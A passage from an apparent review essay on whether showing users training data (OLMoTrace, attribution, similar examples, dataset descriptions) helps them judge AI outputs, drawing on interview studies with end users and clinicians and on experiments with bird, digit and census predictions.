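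The same problem arises whenever a chatbot paraphrases. If it rewords a paragraph from a field guide, OLMoTrace may miss the guide and highlight a common phrase from an unrelated page.

### Where the tool stands now

Developers have had the clearest successes with tracing. Liu told VentureBeat that OLMoTrace had helped Ai2 find poor examples in the data for the last stage of OLMo 2's training. Ai2 (2026) describes how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open data to trace unwanted behaviour in a model.

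It's less clear whether ordinary users can still use OLMoTrace. Ai2's December 2025 newsletter (Ai2, 2025) described it as a feature of the Playground, a website where anyone can try Ai2's models. Ai2's August 2026 newsletter (Ai2, 2026) and its 30 November 2026 announcement of new models both mention the Playground but not OLMoTrace. The search engine behind OLMoTrace is still in use. According to the August newsletter, researchers at Stony Brook University are using it to find earlier uses of phrases from books that appear to be AI-written.

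### Cause, precedent, source and similar case

A user who sees a training document beside an answer could take it for any of four things.

| The document as | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | Without it, the model would have answered differently | Retrain the model without it |
| A precedent | It contains the same words as the answer | Search the training data |
| A source | It supports the answer and is reliable | Read it and judge |
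| A similar case | It resembles the user's case in a way that matters | Compare the two |

Influence functions estimate which training data caused an output, though they aren't very reliable for single documents. OLMoTrace finds precedents for an output in the training data. The links in AI search results are supposed to be sources, though users rarely open them. The Merlin mock-up showed training photos as similar cases.

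One document can be all four, but being one doesn't guarantee that it is another. Suppose a chatbot repeats a myth about how to tell hemlock from cow parsley, and OLMoTrace finds the same sentence on ten web pages. The pages are precedents, and together they may well have caused the mistake, but none is a good source because they're all wrong. The more widely a myth has spread, the more precedents the tool can find, so a long list of matches may make a false claim look well supported. A botanist's article published after the model was trained can't be a cause or a precedent, but it may be the best source available.

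Which of the four someone needs depends on what they want to do. A developer repairing a model needs causes. A novelist worried about copying someone else's sentence needs precedents, whether or not the sentence is true. The walker who may have found hemlock needs a source, or a similar case with a reliable label.

Gurioli and colleagues distinguish finding a possible original from showing that the model memorised it, deciding whether its reuse is plagiarism, and establishing who wrote it.

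In AI search, a page the system retrieves can be both a source for the answer and a cause of it, even if the page wasn't in the training data. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished, so the documents it displays can't have influenced the answer through retrieval.

### Closed training data

Most people couldn't trace their chatbot's answers even with a perfect method, because the companies behind most commercial models don't give users access to the training data. The data can be unavailable even when the model itself is public. Meta lets people download Llama 2, but because its training data wasn't available, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) searched a different public collection. The search could show that the model reproduced text from that collection, but not that it had learned the text there.

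Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 names only a few other models with public training data, including Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. A company with closed data could still run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the results. Users would see the documents the company chose to display, but could not check whether it had left any out.

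## Interviews about training data as an explanation

A company that could trace its chatbot's answers to training data would still need to know whether users want to see the results, and researchers have rarely asked them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who use or build AI systems at work, only four of whom were end users. The 2024 paper by Nguyen and colleagues that supplied the previous section's definition of attribution draws on the same interviews.

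The interviews took place between June and September 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers wanted to interview people in fields that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment, where rules about transparency are most likely. These people are hard to recruit, so the researchers approached people in their own network.

They asked participants how they worked with AI, what part training data played in their work and what they thought of training-data attribution. None of the ten had come across attribution before. The prepared questions cover its definition but don't mention an example, so participants were apparently judging it from a description, whereas Merlin users had at least seen mock-ups.

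### What the four end users wanted

Two of the four worked in human resources in Germany. One had been using a chatbot for a month to improve their written English and to look up things they would once have googled. They sometimes wanted to use it to learn about an unfamiliar subject, but knew too little to tell whether the answer was right.

The other had a year's experience with their company's internal chatbot and trusted it enough to send colleagues there with simple questions. But colleagues often asked it the wrong questions. This person wanted the chatbot to explain why a badly phrased question couldn't get a good answer, so that people could ask again more precisely. The published quotation is a heavily edited translation from German, but nothing in it concerns training data.

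The third end user worked in health care in Germany and had six years' experience with machine learning. They used a chatbot for English and research ideas, and they also used clustering, which groups cases without learning from labels. Nguyen and colleagues don't quote this person on attribution and report only that the three chatbot users were interested in training examples that gave more information about their request or helped them ask better questions. It isn't clear how many wanted each.

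The fourth was a doctor in Switzerland who used AI predictions to support diagnoses and had found heatmaps on radiology images incomplete. A heatmap might highlight the base of the lungs beside a prediction of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but it didn't show why the answer wasn't pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The doctor was interested in seeing training cases similar to the patient's, to judge how far to trust a prediction. They were also curious whether the model had learned from good data, but called this a luxury that takes time. They would hardly have time to look at explanations, and called back-and-forth exchanges with the system "absolutely unrealistic". Shen and colleagues' participants, who were polishing scientific abstracts, had liked such exchanges.

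### Which wishes attribution could meet

| Wish | Who had it | Would attribution provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| More information about a request | Chatbot users | Sometimes, but a search would do it better |
| Help with asking better questions | Chatbot users | No |
| Similar cases, to judge a prediction | Doctor | Not reliably |
| Why one diagnosis and not another | Doctor | Possibly |
| Whether the model learned from good data | Doctor | No, a description of the dataset would |

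Someone who wants to know more about a subject needs a good source, and the training examples that most influenced an answer often aren't good sources. For instance, an employee asking about parental leave needs the company's current policy, which may be newer than the model. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, which largely meets this need without training data attribution.

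Advice on phrasing a question isn't attribution either. An attribution tool might display a sample conversation from the chatbot's training data, but it would select that conversation for its influence on the answer that disappointed the user, not for being a good example to copy. A short list of sample questions from the company would probably help more.

The doctor's wish for similar cases sounds closer to attribution, but the most similar cases aren't necessarily the most influential. Take a simple model that multiplies each of a patient's features by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. Suppose it learned by reducing its squared error. The crudest influence estimate, which compares only the two gradients, then ranks past patients by the size of

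$$r_z \,(x_z \cdot x').$$

Here $r_z$ is the model's error on past patient *z*, and $x_z \cdot x'$ roughly measures how similar that patient's record is to the new patient's. Because the formula multiplies the two, a past patient who closely resembles the new one scores zero if the model predicts the past patient's outcome exactly. A less similar patient whose outcome the model gets badly wrong can rank higher. Deep networks are more complicated, but an example still usually changes the model's parameters less once the model fits it well.

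Attribution therefore tends to bring up odd or mislabelled cases. That suits some of the developers interviewed, who wanted to see such examples. A doctor deciding whether to believe a prediction would often learn more from typical patients with a confirmed diagnosis. An ordinary similarity search can find those in the training data or in the hospital's own records. The advantage of searching the training data is that finding nobody like the patient gives the doctor a reason to be cautious.

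Attribution is best suited to addressing the complaint about heatmaps. A tool could score each training image's effect on the predictions of atelectasis and pleural effusion separately, then show the images that favoured one diagnosis over the other. The doctor, who had already said there was no time for such work, would still have to work out which features of those images mattered.

Access is a further obstacle. Hospitals and employers often buy their AI systems, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that what outsiders can trace depends largely on what the developers disclose. The interviews suggest that purchased products often have no good channel for feedback, so users mainly complain once faults pile up. A doctor who spotted a mislabelled training image might have no easy way to get it corrected.

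### Two readings of the same interviews

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that end users are open to training data as an explanation but don't necessarily prioritize it. They urged researchers to study how attribution could help people and AI systems work together. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that training data is "generally not interesting" to people who only use a system. They still thought attribution could help end users decide when to trust a model, but chose developers as its main audience and studied only developers in the follow-up.

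Both papers use the same evidence. They describe the same ten people and give the same figure for final agreement between the two researchers who coded the transcripts (80.3%), but they report different details. According to the 2023 paper, the two human-resources workers didn't know what data their chatbots had learned from. The 2024 paper adds that this didn't matter much to them because they couldn't change the data, but it leaves out the chatbot users' interest in examples with more information.

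These statements are compatible. Someone can be indifferent to what a chatbot learned from and still welcome another page on the subject they asked about, whether or not the model was trained on it. The 2024 reading therefore seems closer to what these users thought of training data. The 2023 reading shows that they would accept help, but neither reading shows a demand for attribution.

"Generally" is still a strong word, since the paper cites only two people to support it and the doctor was curious. The health professional who used clustering is also hard to classify. The 2024 paper lists this person as a user but cites them to support statements about developers, such as that data problems are a main cause of bad results. They were also interested in finding faulty training data. If this person was partly a developer, the study had only three clear end users.

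The human-resources workers' reason is plausible. *Questioning the AI* (2020), which draws on interviews with people who design AI products, similarly reports that explanations of training data mattered where users could change the data. It also reports that users mostly ask about the data to judge what a system can do, especially when they start using it. But some information about the data can be useful even to people who can't change it. The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study, for example, wanted to know who had labelled it.

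### How many examples developers wanted

For the follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues had 31 developers try a mock debugging tool between June and August 2024. The two scenarios involved a model misidentifying a bird and misjudging a loan application. The developers could display one to ten training examples and rank them by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight.

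Developers chose ten examples, the most the tool allowed, in 64% of the settings they submitted, and some might have chosen more if they could. Nobody chose one or two. The developers commented that a group of examples gave them an overview of the error and let them test their ideas about its cause. They had no clear preference between removing, relabelling and reweighting.

Studying ten examples can be worth a developer's time because fixing one fault may improve thousands of later predictions, whereas the same effort helps a doctor with only one patient. A doctor who reads 50 scans a day and looks at ten images for each, at ten seconds per image, would spend more than 80 minutes a day on them. The survey didn't include end users, so it can't show how many examples they would choose.

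### Clinicians on the dataset as a whole

There are still few interviews with end users about training data, and the newer ones hardly cover the examples behind a particular output. Clinicians have mostly talked about the dataset as a whole.

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024. Most thought clinicians should be able to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. To do this, clinicians needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom it left out. They also thought it important to know whether some groups or outcomes were much rarer than others, but found the sample text on this too technical.

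Mingels and colleagues cite a breast cancer tool that estimates the risk that the disease will return after patients have completed curative treatment. In one study, people used it to guide decisions about the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. A sentence about which patients the tool was for could have warned them, but records of individual training patients might not have, since those patients could have looked much like the one awaiting treatment.

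Of the 26 clinicians invited, eight took part and eight others declined for lack of time. Those who made time for an hour-long interview about AI documentation may also be more willing than other clinicians to read it.

In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues return to their interviews, as Nguyen's team did, and question their earlier assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use. Clinicians disagreed about which information was relevant and which was excessive, and they cared more about how to act on a prediction than about how the model worked. Some learned by experimenting. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. Some Merlin users had tested their app in a similar way.

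*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland who work with devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation in response. Four doubted that training data could capture the full range of patients' symptoms. Three, all with research interests, wanted access to the raw data. When the interviewers asked about displays, nine favoured charts or statistics summarising the training data, and one suggested showing groups of symptoms so that a doctor could see where a patient belonged. Without prompting, only three brought up formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the most important features.

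Schopp and colleagues don't report anyone asking which past patients had led to a particular output. They themselves suggest showing similar patients, to match how doctors already reason. All 20 clinicians had published research in the field and nine were professors, so the average doctor would probably be even less interested in raw data.

Laypeople came closest to asking for individual training cases. Jin and colleagues report that some of the Vancouver participants, when they saw the card about training data, wanted to find their own place in the dataset and look up similar, typical or contrasting cases. They wanted to explore the data and choose the comparisons themselves, which requires a searchable dataset but no influence scores.

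### Comedians and writers

Creative workers have more reason than most users to care what a model was trained on. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) reports on focus groups with comedians who had tried writing with language models. Several suspected that the models' jokes didn't sound authentic because the training data contained too little by people like them. One noticed a lack of references and styles from their own part of the world.

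These comedians explained the output by pointing to the training data, without any tool. Attribution would be a poor test of their theory, because it ranks the documents a model learned from and can't list the ones that were missing. A breakdown of the training data by region or language would be more useful.

The comedians also worried about unintentionally plagiarising works in the training data. OLMoTrace could help with that, at least for lines copied word for word, whereas a web search could miss a book or script that the model had learned from.

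Researchers have also interviewed writers about training data, but mainly as people whose work companies use. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) summarises interviews by Gero and colleagues, in which writers were more concerned about imbalances of power than about the technology itself. Attribution might help such writers show how much their work contributed to a model and claim payment for it. They would then be using attribution as evidence in a negotiation rather than to explain an answer they had received.

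## Experiments that showed people training data

The Swiss doctor in the interviews wanted to see training cases like the patient's, to judge how far to trust a prediction. Several teams have tested this idea, mostly with photos or short records and with non-experts. A few researchers have instead given people a description of the whole dataset.

### Similar photos beside the AI's label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Giang Nguyen, Kim and Anh Nguyen asked 320 people online to judge whether an AI had labelled photos correctly. About half judged photos of everyday objects and animals, and the rest judged photos of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the AI's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three training photos with the same label. The researchers chose the three whose features, as extracted by the model, were most similar to those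 of the photo being judged.

The AI was right about only a third of the images. It had mislabelled another third, and the researchers had altered the rest in barely visible ways to make the AI fail. On everyday images, people who were shown similar photos judged 76.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score and 72% to 74% for those who saw heatmaps. On images of dogs, the photos lowered people's accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

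The result for dogs was different when the researchers estimated how people would do on unaltered photos, with right and wrong labels as common as they are in practice. People shown similar dog photos would judge 82.9% of labels correctly, more than any other group and slightly more than software that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 50% (81.1%).

Part of the reason is that most kinds of explanation made people accept more labels, which helps only when the AI is usually right. But that can't be the whole reason, because on unaltered photos, people shown similar photos did better than the other groups by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Half the labels on the unaltered photos were wrong, so accepting more labels would have made no difference by itself.

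The photos helped most clearly when people could see a mismatch. In one case the AI labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the lorikeets in the training photos had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. Photos could also confirm a correct label, as when part of an African hunting dog was hidden and close-ups of others helped people recognise it. On the altered dog photos, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and people who didn't know the breeds took the likeness as confirmation of the AI's label.

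Everyone in the experiment, including those with only the confidence score, first saw a short definition and three random training photos of the named object or breed. The experiment therefore measured what similar photos add to random ones. Similar photos did help with everyday objects, although some Merlin users had thought they added nothing. Giang Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photos did better than the five who saw heatmaps (76.7% compared with 68.0%), but the groups were very small.

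### Photos of the alternatives

All the examples in that experiment came from the category the AI had predicted, which makes mistakes hard to spot, as with the Merlin mock-up. In *PCNN*, Giang Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a way to avoid this problem with 60 people at their university. Each person judged 30 bird identifications, about half of them wrong. One group saw five similar training photos of the species the AI had predicted. The other saw one photo from each of the five species the AI ranked most likely.

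| | Five photos of the named species | One photo of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 33 | 27 |
| Accepted right identifications | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Rejected wrong identifications | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only the named species accepted more than three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. Photos of the alternatives more than doubled the share of mistakes people caught, but also made them reject more correct answers.

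Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, switching to photos of the alternatives changes accuracy by

$$0.270\,(1-p) - 0.112\,p,$$

which is positive only when *p* is below about 71%. The AI in this study was right about 88.6% of the test photos. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would judge about 83% of identifications correctly with the single-species display and 76% with the alternatives. Accepting everything would score 88.6%.

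This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. At the AI's real accuracy, photos of the alternatives would still be worth showing if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is easily true for a walker who might pick hemlock, but not for someone keeping a list of garden birds. The alternatives may also help people find the right species after they reject the AI's answer, but the experiment didn't test this because participants only answered yes or no. It also doesn't show whether either display was better than none, because both groups saw photos.

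*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduced image classifiers that compare parts of a new photo with matching parts of training photos, and showed people the matches so they knew where to look. The matches helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than similar photos alone did. On both everyday images and birds, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Merlin users had preferred a display like this. The display is also faithful, because the classifiers use the matches to reach their answer.

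### Examples with the AI's track record

A display can also include each training example's correct answer and the AI's prediction for it. Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed this information to 26 people. Half used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half used short biographies to guess people's professions.

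Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then thought aloud as they judged the same cases with an AI that got ten of them right. For eight cases they saw feature attribution (a bar chart or highlighted words), and for each of the other eight they saw the two most similar cases in the training data.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
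| Person with AI and feature attribution | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people saw similar cases, they did better than they or the AI did alone. They did more than copy the correct answer from the most similar case, which would have scored 63% on income and 60% on professions. When the AI was wrong, feature attribution made people less accurate than they had been alone, while similar cases left their accuracy about the same.

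The paper's breakdown of individual decisions shows that participants resisted the AI's mistakes more often when it had also been wrong about both similar cases. Participants who saw similar cases faced 78 wrong predictions. In 23 of these, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. Whenever the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, its prediction was also wrong.

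Much of the benefit therefore came from the AI's record on similar cases, which a product could report in one sentence. The cases themselves also helped. Participants could check whether they were similar, and some noticed details they had missed. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist, but switched to teacher after seeing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation.

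The warning only works if the AI makes mistakes on its own training data. A model that has learned its training data almost perfectly would get nearly every similar training case right, even if it was unreliable on new ones. Developers could avoid this by showing similar cases they had kept out of training. These cases would not explain where the model's answer came from, but they would be a better guide to whether to believe it.

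Valerie Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. The sample was small, and nearly three-quarters of participants often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Everyone judged the cases alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Participants saw the two kinds of explanation in random order, so practice does not account for the difference between them. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

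Participants also didn't recognise what had helped them. Eleven preferred feature attribution and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of those eleven had done better with similar cases. Some liked highlighted words because they could read faster, but this faster reading may also be how the highlights led them to wrong answers.

A much larger experiment was less favourable to examples. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people predict which trees grew in an area. The researchers compared similar cases with two kinds of feature-based explanation, with statements of what would have changed the AI's prediction, and with no explanation. According to Valerie Chen and colleagues, similar cases did less than feature-based explanations to help people rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

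Valerie Chen and colleagues think the choice of examples explains the difference. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the AI had predicted correctly, and always included one with the same prediction as the new case and one with a different prediction. Participants couldn't learn from these examples that the AI did badly on similar cases. This explanation is plausible, although the tasks and participants also differed.

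The extended version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that the effects of explanations also depended on how much people knew about the task. When people had little expertise, many of the explanations failed to improve their understanding of the AI, their ability to tell when it was unsure, or their trust calibration. When they knew more, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed worked better than the others.

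### When people can't see the difference

To compare two cases by eye, people need to know which differences matter. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with handwritten numerals. They showed 96 English speakers an AI's readings of familiar digits and of numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw the standard form of each numeral, then rated how correct each reading was. Every reading came with three similar training images.

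People recognised 77% of the AI's mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada. They recognised nearly 100% of its correct readings on familiar digits and 90% on Kannada. They spent about 15 seconds on a mistake in either script, so haste doesn't explain why they missed more mistakes on Kannada.

Someone who grew up with these digits knows that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but someone new to Kannada can see that one numeral has a longer curl than another without knowing whether the curl makes it a different number. Seeing three more images doesn't answer that question, particularly if they all come from the category the AI wrongly chose. The walker has the same problem with photos of cow parsley, unless someone has pointed out the stem.

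Participants nevertheless rated the images beside mistakes as slightly more helpful for Kannada than for familiar digits (3.71 compared with 3.49 out of 5). Ford and Keane conclude that examples did not help people detect mistakes in the unfamiliar script. But because everyone saw examples, the experiment shows only that they did not make up for a lack of knowledge.

Earlier experiments did include people who saw no examples, but used only familiar digits. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people, in which similar training images made the AI's mistakes seem more correct. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, also found that examples changed only how people saw mistakes. According to Ford and Keane, people in that work still recognised the mistakes as mistakes. They may simply have understood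 how the AI came to misread an untidy digit, which is reasonable to learn from an example. People gave ratings but made no decisions, so the results don't show whether they would have relied on the AI more.

Examples can also improve people's opinion of an AI that has just failed. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 players of QuickDraw, an online game in which an AI tries to recognise people's sketches. When it failed, some players saw training drawings of the object they had been asked to draw. These players felt they understood the system better than other players did, and thought it more capable. Others saw drawings that resembled their own but showed different objects. These did not always improve opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the AI's limitations. A company that chose explanations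 by how much users liked them might therefore drop those that expose its AI's limitations.

### Similar examples and influential examples

All of these experiments used training data, but in those that measured decisions, the researchers looked for examples that resembled the case at hand. They did not use training-data attribution, which estimates which examples affected the model's answer.

| Experiment | Training examples shown | What people did |
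|---|---|---|
| Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021) | The three most similar with the AI's label | Accepted or rejected the label |
| Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2023) | The most similar from one species or from five | Accepted or rejected the label |
| Valerie Chen and colleagues | The two most similar, with any label | Gave their own answer |
| Wang and Yin | Similar cases that the AI predicted correctly | Gave their own answer |
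| Ford and Keane | The three most similar | Rated the label and the examples |

Training examples that resemble an input are easily confused with examples that influenced the model's answer. A caption in Ford and Keane's paper says the three images influenced the AI's answer, but their method finds close matches, giving more weight to the features that mattered to the model. Nobody retrained the model without those images to see whether its answer would change.

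*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that shows people different influential training examples depending on whether they want to interpret a correct prediction, investigate a wrong one or clarify an ambiguous one. That suits a developer who already has the right answers, but an end user often wants an explanation because they don't know whether the prediction is correct.

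There is also a reason to expect influential examples to work differently from similar ones. As the formula for the simple patient model showed, influence depends on how badly the model predicts a past case as well as on how similar that case is. Suppose the AI has 50 past cases that are about equally similar to the new one, and it is wrong about five of them. If a display picks two of the 50 at random, the chance that the AI is wrong about both is

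$$\frac{5}{50}\times\frac{4}{49} \approx 0.8\%.$$

If the display picks the two most influential examples, both will probably come from the five mistakes. The warning that worked well for participants in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study would then appear beside almost every prediction, including the correct ones, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

Influential examples could also expose mislabelled training photos, such as hemlocks labelled as cow parsley, but a user who could spot such an error would probably not need the app.

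Researchers could test this by showing people the same predictions with influential, similar or random training examples. The random examples would serve as a control, because people may accept an answer more readily when anything that looks relevant accompanies it, as happened with citations. If influential examples did no better than similar ones, there would be little reason to do the extra computation for end users.

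### Traced text from language models

The evidence for chatbots is even more limited. There seems to be no published experiment in which people saw the training text that a language model's answer was traced to and then decided whether to accept the answer. Researchers usually test the tracing methods themselves. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports checking its estimates against models retrained from scratch. This check shows whether a method finds influential text, but not whether readers can use that text.

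Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, come closer to what a reader would need. They further trained nine language models on a set of articles called FakeWiki, so they knew where the models could have learned the facts. They then measured how often a tool ranked the article supporting a model's response in its top ten results. The best ordinary search method did so 37.3% of the time on average, and a tool they had trained for the purpose did so 52.2% of the time. Even with the better tool, someone who read all ten articles would find no support for the response in nearly half of cases. Li and colleagues stress that a test has to separate articles that support an answer from those that merely share its topic or wording, which readers would also have to do.

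In the experiments with Theta, links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues had chosen relevant and mostly accurate pages. Text traced to the training data may not help in the same way, because it could be the source of the chatbot's mistake.

The photo experiments are a poor guide too, because they worked best when people could see that the examples didn't fit. OLMoTrace displays only passages that match the answer word for word, so the passage and the answer will always agree, whether the statement is true or false. The useful differences are elsewhere on the source page, in its date, its author or the sentence after the match. People would have to read the page closely to find them, which they rarely do with AI search summaries.

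### Descriptions of the whole dataset

Individual examples can't show who is missing from the data. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed descriptions of whole datasets for end users. They started from datasheets, a standard form of documentation for machine-learning specialists, and rewrote the content as questions and answers. Users could open sections on how the developers had collected the data, which people it covered, its recommended uses, its possible problems and general facts about it.

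In a first study, Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people, 15 of them from outside machine learning. All 17 liked the idea of a description of the training data, and 16 thought it could affect their trust in a system. Fourteen thought the prototype covered enough, and three wanted more depth. More than half had not known that AI systems could be unfair. One had assumed that a computer program must be fair because computers are accurate. A description of the data could correct that kind of misunderstanding before any particular decision comes up.

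One of the two machine-learning experts worried that the public wouldn't understand the technical parts, and that a section on problems would lead people to complain no matter how fair the system was. But the non-experts in the second study found the information clear. Companies that shared the expert's worry might leave out the section on problems, which is the one users most need. The clinicians in the Netherlands, for instance, wanted to know which patients a dataset left out.

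The second study had 27 participants and covered four imagined systems. Participants felt that the descriptions affected their trust in a system and helped them think about how developers had trained it. They considered this especially important when the stakes were high. Like the interviews about training data, this study recorded reactions. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept a system's output, so the study doesn't show whether a description helps people rely on a system when they should.

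Descriptions of the whole dataset seem better suited to questions of fairness than single examples. Anik and Bunt cite an experiment by Dodge and others that compared four kinds of explanation, one of which showed a case from the training data. Explanations of the whole model did more to make people feel that it was fair, and could also help them notice model-wide problems. A rejected loan applicant who sees one similar applicant from the training data can ask why the two outcomes differed, but can't tell whether the data covered enough people like them.

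People may not act on such descriptions in the way they say they would. One of Anik and Bunt's participants said the information would increase their trust "unless there is missing information or error in the data". But in the American survey about examining a rash, respondents who read that the training data was unrepresentative were no less likely to choose the AI than when they read nothing about the data.
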